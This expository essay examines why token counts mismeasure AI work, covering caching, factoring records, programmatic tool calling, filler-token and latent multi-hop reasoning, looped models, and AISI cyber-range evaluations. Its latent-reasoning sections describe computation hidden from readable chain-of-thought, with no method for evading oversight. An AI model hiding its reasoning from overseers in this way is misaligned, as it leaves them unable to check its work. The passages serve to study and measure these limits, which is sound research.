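Caching can reverse the comparison between a swarm and a single agent. The swarm has about one seventh as many input tokens in total, but with perfect caching it has slightly more new ones. The single agent has 204,000 new input tokens over 200 steps, while the ten sub-agents have 24,000 each, or 240,000 in total, because each starts with its own prompt.

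A provider can reduce the extra work when several sub-agents' prompts begin with the same text, by processing that text just once. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for programming agents, reports a similar approach in training. It describes runs with sub-agents as trees, since their tokens don't form a single sequence. The system processed the beginning shared by several branches just once, which made training about six times as fast.

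Trimming a transcript reduces input tokens but can interfere with caching. In Moonshot's computer-use tests, K2.5's prompt contained all its earlier thoughts but only the last three screenshots. Once a run has more than three, each new screenshot replaces the oldest one. If the screenshots are mixed in with the thoughts, the provider has to reprocess everything after the removed image. A harness can therefore send fewer tokens at every step but make the provider process more uncached tokens.

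## Factoring RSA-896 with work done outside the model

Kimi's sub-agents are language models, so a complete token count would include their work. But a program that a model starts may use no tokens. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to break a factoring record, and such a program did nearly all the computation.

RSA encryption can be broken by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large public number. RSA-896 is one such number, from an old public factoring contest. Weis (2026) gives its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, and anyone can check them by multiplying. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the graphics chips that also run language models. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one chip working for a year.

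*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, adds that the run used up to 2,048 GPUs. Running all of them for ten days would have used 56 GPU-years, so on average only about 1,100 were working.

### What Claude did and what the factoring program did

The software was CADO-NFS, an open-source program that uses a method called the number field sieve. In 2020 it factored RSA-250, then a record, without a language model, so the token count for that run would be zero. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that tens of thousands of machines worked on the number for a few months, using about 2,700 core-years in total (a core is one processing unit of an ordinary computer chip).

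Claude helped make the program run on much faster hardware. This took skilled engineering and presumably a lot of tokens, but the program did the factoring. It is less clear how much of the ten-day run Claude managed.

Sixteen days before Weis, Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had factored RSA-260. Early coverage in Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly hadn't used any AI, but mentioned conflicting reports from Devin. Lu's own write-up, published six days after the result, confirmed that AI was involved. According to kjfriedo's summary in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the program's settings and organise the computation. Lu stressed that this was better engineering of a known method, not a new mathematical attack.

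| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Size in bits | 829 | 862 | 896 |
| Language model or agent | None | Devin | Claude |
| Factoring work | 2,700 core-years | 13.5 GPU-years | About 30 GPU-years |
| Elapsed time | A few months | About two weeks | Ten days |

RSA-250 and RSA-260 are named for their number of decimal digits, while RSA-896 is named for its number of bits. In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

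Lu's run took about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 to choose the starting formulas, 3,813 to search for useful relations between numbers, and 467 to solve the resulting system of equations. The search produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. If a language model had written out each distinct relation in ten tokens, it would have generated 83 billion tokens.

Weis's figure of 30 GPU-years is approximate and self-reported, but it fits Lu's fairly well. RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260 by the growth formula on *Is RSA broken?*, and Weis reported about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu. Differences in chips or code could easily explain the gap.

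Neither Weis's post nor kjfriedo's summary of Lu's write-up gives a token count, though the summary breaks down the GPU time in detail. We therefore can't compare the two agents' work on the code, only the computation that followed.

### Thirty GPU-years in tokens

Claude's token count would not include the thirty GPU-years of computation, which is about 950 million GPU-seconds. TLDR Dev (2026) reports that a language model on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU, generated 292 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. At that speed, the same GPU time would produce about 280 billion tokens, nearly fifty times as many as o3 used in its 1,024-attempt run on the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles.

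This is only an illustration. A GPU that handles many requests at once generates far more tokens per second in total, while a large model may need several GPUs for a single request. Weis's chips also may not have been H100s.

Converting GPU time to tokens by price gives a much smaller figure. Lu put the cost of the RSA-260 run at about $414,000, or $84 per GPU-day. At that rate, Weis's run would have cost about $920,000, enough to buy 23 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. The two conversions differ by a factor of twelve, so neither is reliable, but both give billions of tokens.

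Claude's token count is missing, but generating the tokens probably took little GPU time compared with the factoring run. If Claude generated a billion tokens while adapting the program, at 292 tokens per second, that would keep one GPU busy for about 40 days, or less than 0.4% of the GPU time used for the factoring run. If each token took ten times as much GPU time as the speed test suggests, the figure would still be under 4%.

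A record of spending could miss the external computation as well. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle GPUs. Lu's write-up, as quoted on Hacker News, describes a run "at no marginal cost" on spare capacity. One commenter objected that modern chips draw more power when working, so even idle capacity costs something to use. The objection is right, and the amount of computation is the same whether someone pays $414,000 for it or nothing.

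### Programmatic tool calling

Programs that a model starts also do a lot of everyday work. Normally, the harness adds every tool result to the model's prompt. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output goes back to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates this with the question of which team members have exceeded their quarterly travel budget.

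The team has 20 people. Claude has one tool that lists them, one that returns a person's expenses and one that gives the budget for each job level. If Claude calls the tools directly, it fetches the list and then makes 20 calls for expenses. Each call returns 50 to 100 lines covering items such as flights, hotels and meals, so up to about 2,000 lines enter Claude's context. Claude then has to add up each person's expenses and compare the total with the budget for their job level.

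With programmatic tool calling, Claude writes one short Python script. The script fetches the team list, looks up the budget for each job level once and requests all 20 people's expenses at the same time. It pauses until the developer's software supplies the results, then adds up the expenses and prints the names of those over budget. Claude reads only that printout, which has two or three names.

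Anthropic gives the size of the raw data as more than 50 kilobytes in one place and 200 kilobytes in another. At four characters per token, that is 12,500 to 50,000 tokens. The printout is about one kilobyte, or 250 tokens. Real counts would probably be higher because expense records contain many numbers.

A log of tool calls would show 20 expense lookups in both runs, and Anthropic's rate limits also count each tool call from a script separately. Someone comparing only token counts would think one run involved far more work than the other.

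The script also reduces the number of calls to the model. Anthropic estimates that putting 20 or more tool calls in one script avoids at least 19 model calls, assuming that Claude would otherwise request one person's expenses at a time. Claude can also request several tools in a single reply, which would avoid many of the same model calls, but all the expense lines would still enter its context.

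Adding up 2,000 expenses takes a computer a few thousand operations, plus the overhead of running the script. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 4,900 trillion operations just to read 50,000 tokens of expense data. The lower token count here reflects less total computation, because the script replaced that reading. Token counts alone can't distinguish this case from RSA-896, where they leave out almost all the work.

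### Published savings and accuracy changes

Anthropic has published several measurements of the feature, all from its own tests. The newer ones are in its current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*.

| Test | Tokens or cost | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 43,588 to 27,297 tokens on average (−37%) | Not given |
| Internal knowledge retrieval | Not given | 25.6% to 28.5% |
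| A benchmark listed as "GIA" | Not given | 46.5% to 51.2% |
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | No change in accuracy |
| BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA (web research) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| τ²-bench (airline, retail and telecom tasks) | About 8% higher cost | No change in scores |

The first three rows come from the original announcement, which doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. It attributes the better accuracy to the code, since a model makes fewer mistakes when a program does the sums than when it has to keep track of many results in text. That explanation is plausible, but the gains are modest and the announcement doesn't report how much scores varied between runs.

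The project-management test is the most useful for comparing token counts. Turning on one feature reduced the billed input by more than a third without affecting accuracy. Two test reports on the same Claude model could differ this much just because one harness had the feature and the other didn't, and readers might conclude that the model had become more efficient.

τ²-bench shows when the method doesn't help. Each turn there involves only one or two tool calls, made in sequence. If Claude has to think about each result before it can choose the next call, a script can't skip the calls to the model in between, and writing and starting the script adds a small cost of its own. Savings on one kind of task therefore don't carry over to another. Anthropic reports typical savings of 20 to 40% on customers' requests that include 10 to 49 tools, and recommends measuring the effect on a sample of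 one's own traffic.

### Tool output that raises the count

When tools return their results directly to the model, the token count can instead overstate the model's work. The whole result becomes prompt tokens, although the model didn't write it and may need only a small part of it. Anthropic gives the example of a 10-megabyte log file that Claude searches for error patterns. At four characters per token, the file comes to about 2.5 million tokens, too many for even a million-token context window. A script could read the whole file and return a short table of error counts.

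A token count can depend more on how much a program prints than on how much computation it does. Suppose a factoring program prints a 20-token progress report every minute for ten days. If the harness passes the whole log to the model, it adds 288,000 tokens to the prompt. If the program writes the log to a file that the model never opens, the log adds no tokens, even though the factoring is identical.

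Waiting can also use tokens. An agent that checks on a ten-day run every ten minutes makes 1,440 calls to the model. If each call resends a 20,000-token conversation, the checks use about 29 million input tokens, even if every check finds the program still running. A harness that calls the model only when the program finishes or fails would avoid nearly all of this.

Tools add tokens even before the model uses them, because the prompt has to describe what each one does. In Anthropic's example of an agent connected to five services, the descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. If an agent calls the model 20 times and resends these descriptions each time, they alone add up to 1.1 million input tokens.

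Anthropic's remedy is a search tool that lets Claude look up tool descriptions as it needs them. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's tests with large sets of tools, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1% with the search tool. The larger prompt had apparently made the task harder.

Estimates of total computation should still include tool output, but tool output is a misleading measure of how much the model wrote or reasoned. Test reports can avoid this confusion by listing input and output tokens separately and stating how much of the input came from tools.

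### Whether outside computation counts as effort

One might object that work done by a tool isn't the model's effort. A student who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on a calculator hasn't thought harder than one who multiplies two-digit numbers on it. By the same reasoning, CADO-NFS and the hardware did the 30 GPU-years of work, and Claude's effort went no further than writing the code and giving the commands.

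This is correct if the aim is to measure the model alone. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. If the adapted program could factor the larger number without changes, Claude might start both runs with nearly the same command. The external computation would rise from 30 GPU-years to about 900, but Claude wouldn't have done any more reasoning. In practice, the larger number would probably need some more engineering, but hardly 30 times as much as RSA-896 did.

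More external computation can be a sign of worse work by the model. Lu estimated that the new code cut the computation needed in practice for the search stage to about a tenth of the best publicly known level. Less efficient code would have used more GPU time for the same factorization, so measuring an agent's effort in GPU-years would give the highest rating to the agent with the slowest program.

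But the objection fails if the question is how much effort the whole task took. Factoring RSA-896 also required GPU computation, which Claude's token count doesn't include. With the same adapted program and a single GPU, the run would have taken at least 30 years. A team with 2,048 GPUs and a team with one could report the same token count, but only the first could finish in ten days. Readers need to know the hardware to judge what the result took and who else could repeat it.

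Reports should therefore list tokens and external computation separately, with the latter in GPU-hours and the type of chip specified. These two figures would still leave out the work of developing CADO-NFS, which people had already used to set a record before Weis and Lu both started from it. An agent that had to write a number field sieve from scratch would probably use many more tokens to find the same factors.

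## How much a model can do in one forward pass

The token count for the RSA-896 run would leave out work done outside the model. Token counts also don't measure how much a model does in a single forward pass. Two models that both answer "105" use about the same number of tokens, even if one worked out the answer and the other guessed.

To study this, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made 21 models answer 907 competition mathematics problems immediately (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, 2025). About 600 of the problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7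 × 5 × 3 = 105.

Greenblatt instructed each model to give only a number and included ten other problems with bare answers in the prompt. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so Claude continued with the number. The first token of the answer then comes from the forward pass that processes the end of the prompt, and a long number takes a few more passes. For some of the models, the table shows the share of problems each one solved.

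| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times | Problem, then counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
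| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% |

The best models went from solving 17% of the problems (GPT-4, March 2023) to solving 45% (Opus 4.5, November 2025). GPT-5.1, released in the same month as Opus 4.5, did only slightly better than GPT-4. Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it replied in a few tokens, and 90.6% when Greenblatt gave it 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

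### Converting the results into human minutes

Greenblatt also expressed difficulty as the time a person would need. Opus 4.5 estimated how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American high-school math contest. With the problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. Repetition increased the estimated solving time at which models solve half the problems by a factor of about 1.3.

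Nobody timed any students, so the minutes are much less certain than the percentages. If the estimates were all double the true times, three to four minutes would be less than two. Greenblatt also considers the estimates unreliable for problems that take less than half a minute.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same kind of measure for longer tasks on which models can reason and use tools. Its estimate for Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* (2025), is about 80 times the figure for immediate answers. We can't use this ratio to measure how much reasoning and tools add, because METR's tasks are very different and its estimate could be anywhere from under two hours to over 20.

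Memorisation could also inflate the scores. On older contest problems, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% right without reasoning and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests it had learned the answers in training. Greenblatt therefore assembled the new set, on which accuracy falls steadily as problems get harder. That is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but some of the problems probably appear in training data, and others may closely resemble training problems. The set also involves a lot of arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to other subjects.

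### Why tokens without content can help

In the last column of the table, the prompt adds "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to 300 after the problem. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, yet they raised Opus 4.5's score by almost six points. Rows of dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well.

Filler can help because the network computes something at every position. Each token passes through all the layers, and at each layer the model can use what it computed for earlier tokens. Without filler, the model has only a few positions after the problem in which to work on it, and filler adds hundreds more. Filler doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent operations, because all the positions go through the same fixed number of layers in parallel. Repeating the problem also adds positions, and it lets the model process the beginning again after it has seen the end.

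A change in the prompt could also have raised the score by making the model treat the question more seriously. To check this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but left it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. With the filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4%, so the improvement evidently came from the filler tokens themselves.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) studied what open models compute during the filler. They asked questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" and translated the network's internal state at each position into the token it most resembled. The first atomic number appeared in the first few filler positions and the second somewhat later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer; when it answered wrongly, both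 numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

The researchers then copied the stored results for the filler positions from one problem into another. In one test with 100 dots, the answer to the first problem moved from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore uses what it computes at those positions.

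The size of the gain depends on the task and the model:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% | 39% to 48% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% | 31% to 46% |

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that older models gained nothing from filler dots, with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scoring the same with them as without. Opus 3 was the first model in Greenblatt's tests to benefit measurably from having the problem repeated. Greenblatt suggests that models reach a fairly sharp threshold of capability, after which repetition helps by a roughly constant amount. This fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain how models learn to use text they would normally have no reason to think about.

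Filler can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, which could multiply four-digit numbers with about 91% accuracy. Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or fruits cut it to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

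Filler tokens raise a model's output token count only if the model writes them itself. Adding 300 filler tokens to a prompt makes DeepSeek V3 perform about 22 trillion more operations but adds no output tokens. Writing 25 counting tokens before its answer raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%, and a reader would have seen only a list of numbers before the answer.

### Recalling facts in sequence

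Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), tested models on questions that require recalling several facts in order. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can identify element 86 as radon.

Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on chains of two facts and from 18% to 34% on chains of three. It raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on chains of two and from 5% to 7% on chains of three. On chains of four, every model did little or no better than chance.

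The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without this being recorded. The same problem affects Gemini's mathematics scores.

Models did better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same length. A model can recall the numbers in a sum at the same time, but each fact in a chain depends on the one before, and the model has a limited number of layers to work through them. Much of the difficulty must also lie in recalling the facts, because Opus 4.5 evidently had enough layers for four links. When the prompt included a lookup table for each link and repeated the question and tables, it followed chains of three perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time.

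Greenblatt tried to rule out shortcuts. Guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and the questions link facts that seldom appear together. How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two invented facts they had been trained on without writing out intermediate steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A model that scores well on well-known facts may therefore be unable to combine newly learned ones without writing out the steps.

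### Size, depth and training

One model may do more per token than another because it has more active parameters, more layers in sequence, or better training that makes the same arithmetic more useful. A computation estimate can reflect size and depth, but it doesn't reflect how well the model was trained.

The effect of size is easy to calculate from published figures, at two operations per active parameter:

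| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Operations for 1,000 tokens | 74 trillion | 64 trillion |
| Estimate from total parameters | 1,342 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

Estimating the work per token from total parameters gives a figure 18 times too high for DeepSeek V3 and 31 times too high for Kimi K2.5. It also makes Kimi appear to do about 50% more work per token than DeepSeek, when it actually does 14% less. Total parameters are still useful for working out how much memory a model needs.

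Depth affects the estimate because each layer adds parameters, but models with the same number of parameters can have very different depths and widths. According to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), the number of parameters in each layer of a standard design is about 12 times the square of the model's width. A model with 20 layers of width 2,048 and one with 80 layers of width 1,024 therefore both have about a billion parameters. Leaving attention aside, both need about 2 billion operations per token, but the second can carry out four times as many successive steps, each using the result of the one before, before it has to output a token.

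Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model can do in one forward pass. It builds on Google DeepMind's definition of opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person could read, such as a written token. A longer chain doesn't necessarily make a better model. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), adding depth worked better than adding width in models with under a billion parameters, but other research found that depth made little difference.

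The two Kimi models help isolate the effect of training, since K2.5 is a further-trained version of K2 with the same number of active parameters. Without filler, K2 solved 27% of the two-fact sums and 18% of the equations, while K2.5 solved 39% and 31%. On the sums, K2.5 did better without filler than K2 did with it. The test conditions weren't identical, but both models used the same amount of computation per token, so training probably accounts for most of the improvement.

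Greenblatt's mathematics results support the same conclusion. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 22 billion active parameters, did slightly better than DeepSeek V3, which has 37 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in depth and scored nearly the same on generated arithmetic.

### Models that run their layers more than once

Even the active parameter count is misleading if a model uses the same parameters several times per token. In a looped model, the output of a group of layers goes back through the same layers before the model chooses a token, which adds depth without adding parameters.

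*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Each token can go through the whole stack of layers up to four times. On most benchmarks, the models matched standard ones with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The usual rule of two operations per parameter gives 5.2 billion operations per token for the larger Ouro model, but its four loops raise this to about 20.8 billion. A standard model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion. Ouro matched a model three times its size and uses less memory, but at four loops it does about 30% more arithmetic per token.

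Ouro can also stop early on easy tokens. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The model calculates the total chance that it would have stopped by now, and stops looping once this passes a threshold. Suppose the gate gives 20% after the first loop, 50% after the second and 70% after the third. The chance of having stopped is then 20%, 60% and 88%. With a threshold of 50%, the token gets two loops, and with a threshold of 80% it gets three. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% therefore increases the computation for this token by half without changing the token count.

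Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining the facts they had stored.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured what each loop is worth by training 116 small models with between one and eight loops. They calculated an effective size, the number of parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well after training on the same amount of it:

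effective size = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop

Here r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that a second pass was as good as a new set of layers, and 0 would mean that it added nothing. With four loops, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so the looped layers perform like fewer than twice as many ordinary ones but take four times the computation. One looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. A better design, which added parallel channels between loops, raised the exponent to 0.65.

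These results come from small models and from a test of how well they predict text. Looped models tend to do better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts than that test suggests. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes a larger looped model, Loopie, that beat an ordinary one on the same training budget. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and runs each layer twice before moving to the next.

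But the two models were matched on training time, not arithmetic. Loopie stores fewer layers, which left memory for larger batches of text and made the hardware more efficient. By the paper's estimate, Loopie performed about 42% more operations per token than the ordinary model. Its training advantage is real, but it doesn't show that looping gets more out of each operation.

Other designs replace written reasoning with internal states. Zhu and colleagues describe Coconut, a method that feeds the network's last internal state back in as the next input, instead of the token an ordinary model would have just written. Each of these "continuous thoughts" takes a forward pass but produces no word, so whether it appears in the token count depends on the software. The model in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reasons in tokens that are abstract symbols with no readable meaning, so its reasoning has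 a token count but no text to convert into characters or bytes.

Models can also send each other internal states instead of text. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in six pairings of Qwen3 models. When both models could see the question, sending internal states gave higher accuracy in every pairing on the three benchmarks used in training, with fewer estimated operations.

### When a small model can catch up by writing more

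A small model can sometimes make up for doing less per token by generating more tokens. Written reasoning, unlike filler in a prompt, lengthens the chain of computation, so the model can build on its intermediate results. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on problems that included mathematics, calendar planning and navigation, and found that working step by step could help with all these types of problem.

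DeepSeek's V4 models show that using more tokens with less arithmetic per token can reduce total arithmetic without lowering performance. Flash uses about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as Pro, but it needed only slightly more tokens to match Pro on OckBench. Much of this result may come from training, since Flash would have fallen far short if each of its tokens had contributed only a quarter as much as one of Pro's.

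Qwen3.5-9B had the longest outputs on OckBench but the lowest accuracy. Writing more steps helps a reliable model much more than an unreliable one, because long reasoning requires a model to get each step right or correct its mistakes. If a solution takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time without correcting itself, only 37% of its attempts will be free of mistakes. At 99.99% per step, 90% will be.

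Extra tokens also do little to make up for missing knowledge. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a model can store two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 2.6 billion parameters can store about 5 billion bits and one with 8 billion can store about 16 billion. Reasoning may help the smaller model find or combine facts it has learned, but if it never stored an actor's birth year, it would have to guess or look it up.

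## What a shared token budget holds equal in cyber evaluations

Safety evaluators often have to compare models whose size and reasoning they can't see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this by giving each model the same token limit. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help.

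AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines and 32 stages. AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI calls the stages "steps", but one stage may take many calls to the model. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI plots the average number of stages completed against the tokens used so far. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

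AISI also has 96 narrower tasks that test particular skills. It compared open-weight and closed models on 70 of them, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to stage 11 and then stalled, reaching about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

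### How results change with the budget

The token limit greatly affects these results. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also found that models solved about 8% of the narrower tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million, and another recent model's rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

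A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a person would need. Token counts rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

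The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

### What fills a 100-million-token run

AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, or $0.85 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $5 per million ordinary input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million tokens read from the cache. An average of $0.85 is possible only if at least 92% of the tokens were read from the cache, which holds text the harness had already sent. At these prices, Opus 4.6 wrote at most about 1.4 million of the 100 million tokens.

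The budget therefore mostly limits how much the model can reread. The accounting identity counts a cached token only once, but this budget counts it again at every call.

The number of calls that fit in the token budget depends on how quickly the conversation grows. Suppose a run starts with a 5,000-token prompt and each call adds 1,000 tokens. The table, which counts only input tokens, shows how the number of calls changes with the tokenizer, the amount of text and the harness.

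| Difference from the basic run | Calls within 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 443 |
| The tokenizer produces 30% more tokens | 388 |
| Each call adds twice as much text | 314 |
| The harness trims the conversation to an average of 50,000 tokens | 2,000 |

The tokenizer makes a modest difference here, while trimming more than quadruples the number of calls. An evaluator can remove most of the harness effect by applying the same trimming rule to every model. Conversations can still grow at different rates, though, because some models keep their earlier reasoning in the context and others drop it.

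Even for one model, the number of actions doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. In the basic run, a tenfold increase to 10 million tokens would allow 137 calls, only about three times as many.

### What the limit leaves free

A shared token budget limits only the token counts T_b in the identity W = Σ_b (T_b × c_b) + X, and those counts depend on each model's own tokenizer. A model can also stop before it reaches the limit, so models with the same budget may use different numbers of tokens.

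The work per token, c_b, can differ between models by any amount, and outsiders can't calculate it for Opus 4.6. Prices give only a rough indication. AISI estimates that the 100 million tokens that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Prices also depend on profit margins and cache discounts, so the 71-fold gap between Opus and DeepSeek doesn't measure the difference in computation, but it does show that the same token budget can cost very different amounts.

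External computation, X, is also outside the limit, although the range may restrict the machines available for it.

The effort setting also affects how a model uses its token budget. At a high setting, a model may think longer before each action and take far fewer actions than it would at a low setting.

### Getting further on the same allowance

Opus 4.6 got further than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones with the same 100 million tokens. This comparison is cleaner than most because both models predate Anthropic's new tokenizer and a full run costs about $85 with either.

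Opus 4.6 may have done more computation per token, run longer programs or divided its tokens differently between thinking and acting, so getting further on the same token budget doesn't mean it got further with the same effort. Opus 4.7's new tokenizer would also change how much text fits into the budget.

A model's curve helps show whether the limit held it back. If progress stopped well before the limit, as with GLM-5.2, more tokens alone probably wouldn't have helped much. AISI adds that a stall isn't enough to tell whether the model lacked cyber skills or couldn't sustain a long plan. If the model was still making progress at the limit, its score is only a lower bound.

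McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. It therefore makes little sense to describe a new model as a fixed number of times more efficient than an old one. On some tasks the old model might fail at any budget, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

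### Time and cost on Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost:

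| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Both Astra models cost about $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median cost was 61% lower, but it didn't necessarily use 61% fewer tokens. Calculating the token counts would require each model's prices and the share of its input that came from the cache.

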